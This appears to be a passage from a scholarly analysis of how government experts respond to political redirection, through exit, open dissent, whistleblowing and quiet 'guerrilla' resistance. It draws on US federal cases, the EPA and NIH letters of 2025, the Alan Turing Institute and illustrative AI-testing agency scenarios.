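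Mark Richardson extended the argument from exit to effort and skill in *Politicization and Expertise* (2019). Unlike Gailmard and Patty, he uses politicisation to mean the concentration of policy influence among political appointees, a definition he gave in his dissertation, *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (2017). An official who loses influence to appointees gets less in return for her expertise, and she can either leave or stay and stop adding to what she knows.

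Richardson's survey of federal executives found that officials whose policy preferences differed from those of their appointed superiors were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build expertise. The direction of cause is uncertain, because an already unhappy official may be more inclined both to see the agency as politicised and to look for another job. If he is right, though, a count of departures would miss some of the damage, because an agency can keep all its chemists and still fall behind if none of them has learned how to test the newest models.

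### Quitting with clean hands

In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official leaves when her influence is worth less than the extra pay. Some officials also leave because they do not want to carry out a policy they think is wrong. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models this wish for "clean hands". A president and an official each work on policy proposals, and harder work makes success more likely. If the president succeeds, he can impose his own policy. The official then either helps carry it out or resigns, in which case a slacker replaces her and the policy still goes ahead.

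The expert's one reason to stay is that a friendlier president may later take office and accept her proposals. She resigns if the immediate pain of carrying out the hostile policy outweighs the value of that chance.

Whether an official resigns under a hostile president depends on how much she wants policy to change. Suppose current policy is at 0 on a scale, a hostile president's ideal is −0.2, a friendly president's is 0.75, and each is equally likely to win the next election. A moderate official's ideal is 0.5 and a more extreme official's is 1.5. When the hostile president imposes his policy, each official loses 0.2 by staying, because policy has moved that much further from her ideal. By the model's equations, the chance to work under a friendly president is worth about 0.06 to the moderate and 0.25 to the extremist, so the moderate resigns and the extremist waits. The extremist expects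 to gain more from a friendly president because she wants a bigger change from current policy. If the hostile president's ideal were −0.3, both would resign.

Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that after several changes of party, an agency could consist mainly of slackers who do little and extremists who are waiting for their side to return. In their model, the first to leave are people who care a good deal but want fairly modest changes, which qualifies Hirschman's suggestion that the people who care most leave first.

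The president who causes these resignations loses little from them, because he already has his policy and the officials who left would not have helped him with the next one. A later president from the other party loses more, because the people who could have developed his ideas have gone. The incumbent therefore has little reason to stop making policy from the White House.

The model assumes that officials cannot sabotage a policy and that a replacement can always carry it out. Both assumptions affect whether exit can restrain leaders. The second is reasonable for an order to stop enforcing a rule, which almost anyone can obey, but much less plausible for a test of whether an AI model can help someone make a chemical weapon. If only one person can run the test, that person's resignation will stop it, even if the president wants it to continue.

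### What personnel records show

The models predict that political change will drive some experts out, but not how many. Bolton and colleagues looked for the effect in personnel records from 1988 to 2011, which covered about 3.5 million people outside the defence departments. They used expert ratings to sort agencies into liberal, moderate and conservative, and treated an agency as mismatched when a president of the opposite leaning was in office. They estimated each career employee's chance of leaving in a given year, controlling for factors including age, education, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

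A new president increased departures most among career members of the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 managers who work just below political appointees. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a new president's first year, according to Bolton and colleagues, a difference of about 110 departures across the government. The increase for all supervisors was only 0.2 percentage points, and the rate for the whole workforce hardly changed. Some middle managers may have stayed longer to compete for the posts that opened above them.

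The political pressures add up over three years. The table starts with executives in agencies that the president favours and adds one pressure at a time.

| Circumstances | Share of senior executives leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| No new president, no mismatch, high priority for the president | 19.75% |
| A new president takes office in one of the years | 21.16% |
| The agency is also mismatched with the president | 23.98% |
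| The agency is also a low priority for the president | 25.85% |

The last figure is 30.9% higher than the first, which is the published study's "nearly one-third". About 26 of every 100 senior executives leave under the worst political conditions, compared with about 20 under the best. By the same estimates, a five-point fall in local unemployment adds 1.5 percentage points to an executive's yearly chance of leaving, almost as much as a new president does.

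The effect of mismatch was strongest in a president's first three years and then faded. Appointees may have learned to trust the career staff, or the people most opposed to the president may have already left and more sympathetic ones replaced them. The records don't show which explanation is right.

These records contain no information about personal views, so the study had to infer an official's views from her agency. Doherty and colleagues avoided this problem by matching individual executives' survey answers to their personnel records. They estimated each executive's chance of leaving her position in every month from March 2015 to July 2017. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to leave in the two years before Trump's election, but liberals were more likely to leave afterwards. There was weaker evidence that people with more authority over policy direction were also more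 likely to leave.

This is the closest evidence available that disagreement itself drives exit, but it covers only the first six months after one change of president. It also measures departure from a post, so it could include executives whom the administration reassigned at the same level. Doherty and colleagues think such departures increase the president's control, because each one lets the administration promote someone more sympathetic.

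In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Turnover among political appointees followed elections closely, but they found no political cycles in the career civil service. A large share of career staff served under leaders of the other party at any given time. These findings can be reconciled with both studies, because a hundred or so extra departures among senior executives would not be noticeable in a workforce of about two million.

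Most technical specialists are not senior executives. Judging by the record up to 2019, a change of president alone would probably lead very few of them to leave.

### The departures of 2025

Events in 2025 went far beyond anything in those data. In January the administration offered most federal employees a "deferred resignation", which let them stop work and draw their salaries until the end of September, then leave. Kucinskas and Zylan, in *Civil servant exodus*, report that 154,000 people accepted buyouts of this kind, while the government fired or targeted for layoff more than 50,000. That is about three buyouts for every removal or threatened removal. Some of the people targeted may have kept their jobs, so the ratio of buyouts to actual removals could be higher.

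Buyouts are exit in the sense that employees chose to take them, but that choice is often weak evidence of what they thought of the new policies. Many employees took buyouts while their agencies were preparing layoffs. Someone who expected to lose her job in the summer could take eight months' pay and leave, or stay and risk getting much less. Others were about to retire anyway and took the money.

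Scientists left in unusually large numbers. About 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left in 2025, or 14% of all such employees at the end of 2024, according to an analysis of federal personnel data published by the journal *Science* in January 2026. At the 14 research agencies that the journal examined, departures of these scientists outnumbered new hires by 11 to 1. Most of the scientists resigned or retired, and only a small share were formally laid off.

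That does not mean most of them left in protest. Either heading could include people who took buyouts, expected a layoff or had lost their research budgets. The figures show that the government quickly lost a great deal of expertise and did not replace it. They also suggest that a government can shed many scientists while dismissing few of them.

Interviews can reveal some motives that records leave out. Kucinskas and Zylan spoke with dozens of federal civil servants during Trump's first term. Around 80% described a conflict between their own values, the standards of their job and what political leaders expected of them, yet only a little over a quarter eventually left the government, so most of those who felt the conflict evidently stayed. Those who left tended to value public service but doubt that anyone would listen. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the percentages may not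 hold for federal staff in general.

Commitment to a mission can also make people quicker to leave. Kucinskas and Zylan cite research by the sociologist Elizabeth Hoffman, who compared an employee-owned food distributor with a conventional company. Workers at the cooperative were more strongly attached to their organisation, but they were also more likely to mention leaving when they had a grievance. She concluded that their greater zeal for its mission made them more willing to consider leaving when they felt frustrated or betrayed.

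### What leaders lose and gain

Exit can deprive an agency of expertise, which is usually what people have in mind when they say it restrains leaders, but it can also lower the share of staff committed to the agency's old mission. In a hypothetical agency of 40 staff, 20 are committed to the old mission. After a redirection, 40% of the committed staff (eight people) and 10% of the others (two people) leave. Of the 30 who remain, 12 are committed. The agency has lost a quarter of its staff, and the committed share has fallen from 50% to 40%.

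The principals now have fewer experts and fewer opponents. If they fill the ten vacancies with people who have no attachment to the old mission, the share of staff committed to it drops to 30%. But losing the same number of people can instead raise that share, depending on why they leave.

| What happens | Staff | Committed to the old mission | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight committed staff and two others leave | 30 | 12 | 40% |
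| The same, and the agency hires ten uncommitted recruits | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| A layoff removes five committed staff and five others | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Two committed staff and eight others leave for better pay | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The last row resembles Gailmard and Patty's agency, where people without strong views on policy are the first to leave for higher salaries. A principal who kept pay low to drive out his opponents could end up with an agency where they make up a larger share of the staff. An outsider who knew only that ten people had left could not tell this case from the first.

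Whether the departures in the first row hurt the principals depends on what they want from the agency. If all ten leavers were equally skilled, and losing one specialist's skills counts as a loss of 1, the principals come out ahead only if the departure of each of the eight opponents is worth more than 1.25 to them. Principals who still need accurate tests of dangerous capabilities would probably put the figure well below that, especially if replacements take a year to hire and train. Principals who want the old work to stop could easily put it higher, since the leavers' main skill was doing that work.

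If expertise is concentrated among committed staff, as Gailmard and Patty's model implies, the agency loses a larger share of its experts than of its staff. It goes from 20 real experts to 12, a fall of 40%. Principals who count staff, or who cannot judge technical work, may not notice until a test goes wrong, by which time a different government may be in office.

Exit can restrain leaders only if they foresee the harm it causes, expect it to affect them and care about it more than about removing opponents. Musk's response to the Digital Service letter gives little sign of that. He called the 21 signatories Democratic holdovers and said they would have lost their jobs if they had not resigned.

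## When experts object: internal dissent, open letters and whistleblowing

The 21 engineers who resigned from the US DOGE Service in February 2025 had little left to lose when they criticised it. Staff who object without leaving keep their pay and some access to decisions, but the people they criticise can still punish them. Their risk depends largely on whom they tell and whether they are reporting wrongdoing or disagreeing with a policy.

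### Forms of voice and their legal protection

Private advice to a superior is the safest form of voice, since giving advice is part of an expert's job. A few agencies also have a formal procedure for dissent. The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections straight to senior officials, and its rules forbid retaliation. About 1,000 diplomats used it in January 2017 to oppose President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary replied that they could support the administration's programme or leave. The administration narrowed the ban that March, but only after courts had blocked it.

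| Form of voice | Audience | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A superior | Whistleblower law covers reports of wrongdoing; the First Amendment does not cover speech that is part of the job | Whistleblower law covers reports of wrongdoing; the Civil Service Code calls for honest advice |
| Formal dissent | Senior officials | Depends on the agency's own rules | Civil servants can take a suspected breach of the Code to the Civil Service Commission |
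| Complaint | An inspector general or regulator | Whistleblower law covers reports of wrongdoing | The same, if the regulator is on an official list |
| Public letter | Voters, the press and the principals | The First Amendment gives some protection to private speech on public matters | Civil servants risk breaching their duty of impartiality |
| Testimony | Congress or Parliament | A statute protects the right to give Congress information | Civil servants speak to committees on ministers' behalf |
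| Leak | Usually a journalist | Whistleblower law covers some reports of wrongdoing, but not the release of classified material | Strict conditions apply, and a disclosure that is itself a crime has no protection |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars American agencies from punishing most federal employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress clarified in 2012 that a complaint about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals such wrongdoing or danger.

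If a tester at the US institute tells an inspector general that a manager altered results to hide a model's dangerous abilities, she is reporting wrongdoing. If she complains that the institute should test for bias as well as for cyberattacks, she is disagreeing with policy, even if she is right, because her superiors have the legal authority to make that choice. If the law protected every objection to a lawful decision, tribunals would have to rule on whether the policy was wise. The distinction is harder to draw when a policy might be dangerous. She may sincerely believe that cancelling a test for chemical weapons risks endangers the public, but the danger from an untested model can be hard to specify until someone has been hurt.

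The First Amendment covers some speech that whistleblower law does not. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court protected public employees who speak as citizens on matters of public concern, unless the employer's interest in running an efficient service outweighs theirs. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it withheld that protection from anything they say as part of their duties. A scientist may therefore have stronger constitutional protection for a letter she writes at home to a newspaper than for a memo to her boss on the same subject.

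Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in government, charities and companies. It protects reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage and attempts to conceal any of these. It does not protect complaints about bad policy, or about bad management that breaks no legal duty. When more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the foreign secretary in May 2025 about Britain's policy on Gaza, the department's top officials replied that anyone who disagreed profoundly could resign.

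### The EPA and NIH letters

American scientists tested their protection in the summer of 2025. Leaders at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun redirecting the agency that February. Grist's *The fight for the heart of the US Environmental Protection Agency* recounts how the new administrator, Lee Zeldin, told the agency to pursue "energy dominance" and help make the United States the world's AI capital, alongside its work on clean air, land and water. The agency cancelled hundreds of grants and took down a tool for finding places where pollution does the most harm. The administration had also cancelled many grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research.

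| | NIH: Bethesda Declaration | EPA: Declaration of Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| Main points | Restore grants cancelled for political reasons; rehire essential staff; drop a 15% cap on universities' overhead costs | Stop undermining scientific consensus to benefit polluters; reverse cuts to research and staff; keep limits on "forever chemicals" in drinking water |
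| Signatories | More than 300 at first, about 90 of them by name | About 270 at first and eventually more than 600, most of them anonymous |
| Leader's response | The letter contained misconceptions, but respectful dissent in science was productive | The letter was "riddled with misinformation" |
| Discipline | None for most; one person spent about six months on paid leave and then returned | About 140 people put on leave; many later suspended without pay and 15 to 20 dismissed |

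The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had himself dissented in 2020, when he co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against Covid lockdowns. NIH staff deliberately echoed its title in their own letter. His mild reply to them may have led EPA staff to underestimate the risk of publishing a letter three weeks later.

Counts of the EPA dismissals vary. In September 2025 the agency's largest union counted nine dismissals of probationary staff, six notices of removal and about 100 two-week suspensions, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). By March 2026 it counted nine removals for misconduct, six dismissals of probationary staff and more than 50 suspensions. The Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) published a letter in which 22 senators put the dismissals at 20. By these counts, between 11% and 14% of the people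 the agency put on leave lost their jobs.

That is enough to change the result of the earlier decision rule. With a 5% risk of punishment, speaking up was worth $13,000 to the scientist in that example. At the EPA's dismissal rate, it would be worth about $4,000 to $7,000. If she kept her job, a two-week suspension would cost her about $6,000 more in pay, leaving almost nothing, so she would do better to take the $220,000 job. Signing anonymously would have avoided most of the risk, but an unnamed chemist's objection is less persuasive because readers cannot check who she is.

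Other agencies mostly left their dissenters alone. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody for similar letters, while the federal disaster agency put more than a dozen people on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. PEER, a campaign group, represents six of the dismissed EPA employees and has an interest in making the EPA look exceptional. But all five agencies were under the same constitution and president, so the differences probably had a good deal to do with who ran each agency.

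EPA leaders had also heard objections from their own advisers. For *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, Bogardus (2026) obtained emails in which Justina Fugh, the head of the ethics office, concluded that the signatories were exercising their free speech rights on their own time. On 1 July a senior official thanked her and wrote that managers were "standing down for now". Two days later the agency began putting signatories on leave. It searched their work computers and email accounts, and ordered them to answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to sign. One of the agency's employment lawyers warned that discipline would carry "significant legal risk", according to Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026). The EPA still charged people with "conduct unbecoming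 of a federal employee", arguing that such conduct can damage morale and efficiency.

The legal dispute depends partly on whether the signatories wrote as citizens or as employees. Zeldin complained that they had written as agency employees and used their official titles, while Fugh pointed out that they had said in the letter that they were acting in a personal capacity. Using a job title probably does not settle the matter, because signing a protest letter was not part of anyone's duties. But Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer whom Bogardus interviewed, warned that the dissenters could lose. Someone who filled in the form on a government computer, for instance, might have broken a separate rule. The agency would have to prove its charge and show that the penalty was reasonable.

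Six of those dismissed appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025, claiming that the EPA had violated their free speech rights and retaliated against them for their perceived politics (Bloomberg Government 2025, *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB*). Their cases were still pending in May 2026. Two months later, seven former employees sued for reinstatement, claiming that the agency chose them for dismissal because they had fewer civil service protections (Wagner 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). In September the union also sued the EPA for ending its contract, alleging that managers had done so partly to make the signatories easier to discipline (Wagner 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

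An EPA spokesperson said the agency had zero tolerance for career bureaucrats "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the administration's agenda. But the signatories had published their objections, and many had signed with their own names. If leaders treat open criticism as sabotage, staff have less reason to criticize openly.

### The Alan Turing Institute

British ministers had much less formal authority over the Alan Turing Institute than Zeldin had over the EPA. The Turing is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but it is a charity, separate from the UK institute that tests advanced models. According to UnHerd, ministers do not choose its chief executive or chair and have no say in its strategy. Most of its public money comes through a research council, and a 2017 law limits how much ministers can interfere in the council's funding decisions.

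In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence, security, intelligence and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that Britain can build or control for itself. He had no power to order the change, but according to BusinessCloud he warned that the institute might lose £100 million in public money if it did not focus more on defence.

Before Kyle wrote, more than 90 staff had signed a late-2024 letter expressing no confidence in the institute's leaders, who were already cutting projects. Someone had also complained to UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees the research councils. The institute said an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns, as Civil Society reports in *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*.

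In August 2025, news emerged that staff at the Turing had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to The Stack, they warned that the institute was in danger of collapse and that its trustees had failed to provide direction or ensure accountability. The commission is on the official list of regulators that British whistleblowers can turn to. Withers' *Charity Commission reports on whistleblowing disclosures made between 2024 to 2025* (2025) records that the commission received 546 such disclosures in the year to March 2025, 54% of them from employees. Because trustees have legal duties to run a charity properly, the commission was the right place for a complaint about governance, but a complaint that health research matters more than drones would have had little chance there.

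UnHerd sided with Kyle. It argued that he was right to want projects in areas such as online safety and health inequality closed, that the complainants were trying to save them, and that the institute had been slow to see the importance of large language models. It rated the institute's defence team much more highly. An anonymous insider told BusinessCloud that the institute had given itself money for projects that never happened and that it had no competence in military AI. The two critics agree that much of the institute's work was poor but disagree about whether the institute was fit for its new purpose. Neither supports the charge of poor work by assessing particular projects. The complainants certainly had jobs to protect, but they could still be right about the trustees.

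UnHerd also reported that the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr, had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. If so, they soon gave way. They wrote to Kyle accepting a duty to do more for defence and national security, and a spokesperson told The Stack that the institute would "close, complete or spin out" a significant number of projects. Work on health and the environment would continue where it suited the priorities of the government and private funders.

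Innes, who had accepted the redirection, announced her resignation in early September. By then the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In such a case the commission examines how trustees are running a charity, and opening one is not a finding against them. The commission had no authority to choose between defence and health research, as long as both served the institute's charitable purposes. Kyle, the minister who had demanded the redirection, moved to another department in the same week, and the institute began looking for a new chief executive to lead the work on defence.

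### Schedule Policy/Career

The EPA had to bring charges against its permanent staff and defend those charges before an outside board. In June 2026 the Trump administration removed that requirement for about 8,000 senior federal employees by moving their jobs into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The White House order that made the change, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, applies to career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character".

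Employees in these posts can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board over suspensions, demotions or dismissals, according to McKenzie's *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (2026). They also get no severance pay if the agency cites poor performance or misconduct when dismissing them. In return, the order requires each agency to set aside a separate bonus pool for them.

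The change in how whistleblowers complain may matter more for voice. Most federal employees can report retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates from outside their agency. Defense One (2026) reports that complaints from the reclassified employees will instead go to their own agency's general counsel. That lawyer is often a political appointee and advises the agency's leaders, who may be the people the complaint is about. The Office of Special Counsel is also less independent than it once was. Its acting head, Jamieson Greer, who was also sent the senators' letter to Zeldin, is Trump's trade representative.

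The order's main justification is that elected presidents must be able to remove officials who influence policy. It cites survey results in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said the new category would let agencies remove people whose views interfered with their willingness to carry out lawful orders, as E&E News reports in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. He also told reporters that it was not a tool for mass layoffs, according to MeriTalk. His first argument has some force, because a permanent official who refuses lawful instructions can frustrate the voters' choice. But supervisors' difficulty in removing poor performers does not justify sending whistleblowers' complaints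 to the agency's own lawyer.

Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page list, some held by several people (*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Many involve personnel, procurement or budgets rather than policy, and the list also includes epidemiologists and other health scientists. The list covers 137 positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which has a workforce of 518, and 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. The administration first estimated that it would move 50,000 employees. Bednar suspects that it started with a small, senior group to win in court before adding others, though an official told MeriTalk that there were no plans to add more.

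Unions and campaign groups had already sued, and the lawsuits could resume once the order named specific posts. In one suit, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote the exception for policy-making posts to cover political appointees, not career staff. Bednar adds the constitutional objection that job protection is a kind of property, which the government has taken away without notice or a hearing. He hopes lower courts will block the change but expects the Supreme Court to be more sceptical.

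Staff of the US institute could be affected through NIST, its parent body. The list includes senior policy advisers at NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026), but it is unclear whether any of them work for the institute. Most of the institute's testers are probably outside the new category, because 97% of the posts in that category are at or above the highest grade of the main federal pay scale. But a tester's warning usually reaches the commerce secretary through managers, and a manager who can lose her job without appeal has more reason to soften or withhold it. AIP also reports that the administration plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information.

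### Being heard and changing a decision

Leaders read the EPA and NIH letters, and ministers and journalists heard about the Turing complaint. But showing that voice worked requires evidence that it changed what leaders did. There is little such evidence at the EPA. Staff had objected to the weakening of the agency's research office, and 18 days after they published their letter, the agency announced that it would eliminate the office.

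NIH better illustrates how easily an observer could give a letter too much credit. A week after the Bethesda Declaration, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore hundreds of cancelled grants, one of the staff's main demands. But researchers and state governments had already sued over the grants in April, and courts had blocked the cap on overheads before the letter too. The letter also had no bearing on the Supreme Court's decision in August to suspend the order to restore the grants.

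Some staff at the Turing had lost confidence in the chief executive, but their complaint may not have caused her departure. Kyle had also suggested in his letter that the institute needed leaders suited to its new focus, so she might have left even if nobody had complained. A change that only the staff wanted, such as a decision to keep a health project that the minister had asked the institute to close, would be clearer evidence of their influence.

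Internal records can help if they cover a long enough period. Anyone who had seen only the EPA's emails of 1 July would have wrongly concluded that the ethics office had stopped the discipline. The office's advice may still have an effect, because the dismissed employees can now use those emails in their defence. Unions have had some success in court on a related matter. The administration still wanted to ask applicants for federal jobs how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders, but a judge blocked the question in September 2026, according to AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union.

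Voice is probably more effective than it looks from public letters, because people tend to write them after private arguments have failed. When an adviser privately talks a minister out of a bad idea, there is no public letter.

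## Quiet resistance and its neighbours: guerrilla government, shirking and sabotage

An adviser who resists quietly works against a minister's policy while appearing to accept it. Unlike arguing with him in private, this hides her disagreement from him. Researchers usually learn of such conduct only when someone confesses or gets caught, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

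### Guerrilla government

Before she became a scholar, Rosemary O'Leary was the director of policy and planning at a state environmental agency. She was 28, and one of her most creative employees was a guerrilla who secretly passed data to environmental groups and reporters. He also attacked the governor's water policies at evening hearings. Her boss shouted at her to fire him.

O'Leary later defined guerrilla government as the actions of public servants who work against their superiors' stated or implied wishes. Guerrillas are usually dissatisfied with what their organisation is doing, but most keep some or all of their opposition secret for tactical reasons. Their motives vary widely. O'Leary's examples include Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania who signed thousands of visas for Jewish refugees during the Second World War, but the term also covers an official who holds up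 a permit out of spite. She also includes people who act in secret and then identify themselves, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 after copying files from the National Security Agency.

Some of the methods she lists take almost no effort, such as stalling, or noticing a superior's mistake and letting it stand. Others are hard work, such as ghostwriting testimony for an interest group or cultivating legislators and their staff. Officials can also resist as a group. During Reagan's presidency, scientists in the EPA's Seattle office agreed on a common strategy without their political appointees' knowledge and did not carry out orders they disagreed with.

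### The Nevada wetlands

In the late 1980s the marshes around Stillwater, a wildlife refuge in Nevada's Lahontan Valley, were short of clean water. Ponds left by a flood had evaporated, and the salts, metals and farm chemicals in the remaining water killed seven million fish, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Three scientists at the federal Interior Department and an official at Nevada's wildlife department wanted Congress to reserve water for the wetlands.

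The "Nevada Four", as O'Leary calls them, stayed in their jobs and campaigned for the bill with allies outside their agencies. They hid their part in the campaign from their superiors, who testified against the bill. They felt that they had to embarrass the government to succeed, even though they were part of it.

The law, which Congress passed in 1990, required the Interior Department to create 25,000 acres of wetlands, about 14,000 of them at the refuge. The Los Angeles Times reported an estimate that this would require buying about 50,000 acre-feet of water a year from local farmers, enough to cover the wetlands two feet deep. The same water could have irrigated almost a third of the farmland in the area. Nevada's voters also backed the wetlands in a referendum.

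The four officials got what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the result. The wetlands provisions were part of a much larger settlement of water disputes between Nevada, California and two Native American tribes, and Senator Harry Reid of Nevada had his own reasons for pushing it through. The Interior Department's leaders lost, but the officials ended up with another principal on their side, Congress, which passed the law when it could have rejected it.

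O'Leary draws on three bodies of research to examine cases like this. Scholars of bureaucratic politics ask who really controls policy. They point out that career staff have power because they have expertise, outlast their appointed superiors and carry out decisions. The Nevada scientists almost certainly knew more about the marshes than any appointee in Washington.

Research on organisations and management treats an agency as an open system that constantly exchanges information and resources with the outside world. Wildlife officials, for example, talk to conservation groups as part of their job, so a superior would struggle to tell when routine contact had become a campaign against him.

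The ethics lens deals with conflicting obligations. The public administration scholar Dwight Waldo listed a dozen that an official may feel, including duties to the law, the organisation, the profession, the public interest and humanity, but he declined to rank them. The guerrillas O'Leary studied did not put their organisations first. They relied on their own interpretations of the public interest, which raises the separate question of whether they were entitled to do so.

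### When secrecy looks safer than speaking

O'Leary found four conditions that encourage guerrilla government: staff have few ways to object inside the agency, they think open opposition would harm them more than covert opposition, the issue touches values they hold deeply, and they believe the policy would get worse if they quit. Any one of these can be enough.

The earlier decision rule can include the condition about costs. Suppose the government scientist has no better job to go to. Speaking up was worth $13,000 to her when the risk of punishment was 5%, and −$2,000 when it was 20%. Suppose she could also keep part of the cancelled testing programme going in secret, which would be worth $25,000 to her, and that she would count getting caught as a $150,000 loss.

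| Risk of punishment for speaking up | Chance that her superiors discover the secret work | Value of speaking up | Value of quiet resistance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $13,000 | $10,000 | Speak up |
| 20% | 10% | −$2,000 | $10,000 | Resist quietly |
| 20% | 20% | −$2,000 | −$5,000 | Comply in silence |

Principals who start punishing critics may therefore push some of them into quiet resistance, unless they also watch their staff more closely. The calculation leaves out conscience. Many officials would feel that deceiving a superior was wrong even if they were sure to get away with it, so quiet resistance is worth less to them than the table suggests.

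O'Leary once helped to plan a leak. She belonged to a group advising on NASA's return to flight after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The two astronauts who led the group at first refused to publish information that reflected badly on NASA, so a minority of members arranged for the group's contract staff to leak a dissenting report. They chose the contractors because the contractors' work would end within a week, and they spent hours discussing how to protect NASA's permanent employees. The astronauts changed their minds and the plan went no further. O'Leary suggests that contractors may sometimes find guerrilla government easier than career staff do, which makes sense if their work is finished and they no longer have a job to lose.

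### Telling quiet resistance from its neighbours

Several other kinds of conduct can look like quiet resistance from outside.

| Conduct | What the official does | What an investigator would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet resistance | Knowingly works against her principals' wishes without telling them | Whether she knew their wishes, and whether they knew about her work |
| Shirking | Puts in less effort than the job requires | Whether she neglects all her work or only the policy she dislikes |
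| Sabotage | Spends effort on making a policy fail | Whether she intended the failure |
| Lawful discretion | Makes a choice that her instructions leave open | What the instructions said |
| Slow compliance | Carries out an order late because of workload, legal checks or confusion | Whether the delay has an ordinary cause that she has reported |
| Permitted continuation | Carries on with old work that principals want, tolerate or have not noticed | Who knew about it, and whether anyone had told her to stop |

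Some of these categories overlap. Sabotage is also quiet resistance when the saboteur conceals it, but much quiet resistance involves no sabotage. The Nevada officials, for instance, were trying to get something built. The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates distinguished people who shirk for an easier day from people who shirk because they oppose a policy. An official who goes slow on a policy she opposes and hides her reasons is both shirking and quietly resisting.

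The hardest boundary to draw is between quiet resistance and work that principals have overlooked. In both cases the principal doesn't know that the work is continuing, so the difference depends on what the person doing it knew about his wishes. A scientist who carries on with a project without mentioning it is defying her minister if he told her to stop and then forgot to check, but not if he never gave any sign that he wanted it stopped.

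### Four responses to an order to change subject

If an AI testing agency orders a scientist to stop studying bias in AI models and start testing whether the models can help with cyberattacks, she could respond in any of four ways.

**She keeps the old project under a new label.** She still measures bias but enters the work in the agency's records as "reliability testing for cyber tools". If she chose the label to mislead her superiors, this is quiet resistance. But a model that answers legitimate security questions for some groups of users and refuses them for others may be a poor cyber tool, and a scientist with broad authority over how to test it could reasonably check for this. It helps to ask whether her manager would recognise the tests as the work he had ordered if he saw them.

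**She delays the new project.** After three months she has produced no cyber tests. She may be waiting for access to the models or for a lawyer's approval, which would be slow compliance. If her other projects have also stalled, she may be exhausted or lazy. Quiet resistance is more likely if she had everything she needed, finished her other work on time and gave her manager false reasons for the delay. If she also wrote faulty tests to make the project collapse, that would be sabotage.

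**She leaks a result** by giving a journalist an unpublished finding that a widely used model treats some job applicants unfairly. The leak is a form of voice. It is also quiet resistance if she hides her identity and knows that her principals want the result kept private. Neither label determines whether whistleblower law protects her.

**She continues with her manager's consent.** Her manager tells her to spend one day a week finishing the study. If he has the authority to allocate her time, this is permitted continuation. If the agency's head has ordered all such work to stop and the manager leaves that work out of his reports, he is resisting quietly, and so is she if she knows about the order. An outsider who knew only that her manager had approved the work could not tell these situations apart.

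### Interviews from the Reagan years

Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, studied Reagan's presidency because it could be expected to produce plenty of quiet resistance. Reagan cut agencies' budgets, reversed their policies and appointed committed conservatives to run them. Golden interviewed 70 current and former career officials, mostly in 1990 and 1991, at the EPA, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Food and Nutrition Service.

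She found few attempts at sabotage. Career staff at the highway agency hardly resisted. At the food agency, leaks and sabotage came mainly from Reagan's own appointees and the consultants they had hired. The civil rights lawyers argued hard with their appointees, and many left or thought about leaving. But once they lost an argument, they presented the administration's case to the courts as strongly as they could. Only the EPA had a small group who repeatedly leaked information and blew the whistle. They worked below the top ranks, and their more senior colleagues disliked them for damaging the agency's image and making the appointees more suspicious of everyone.

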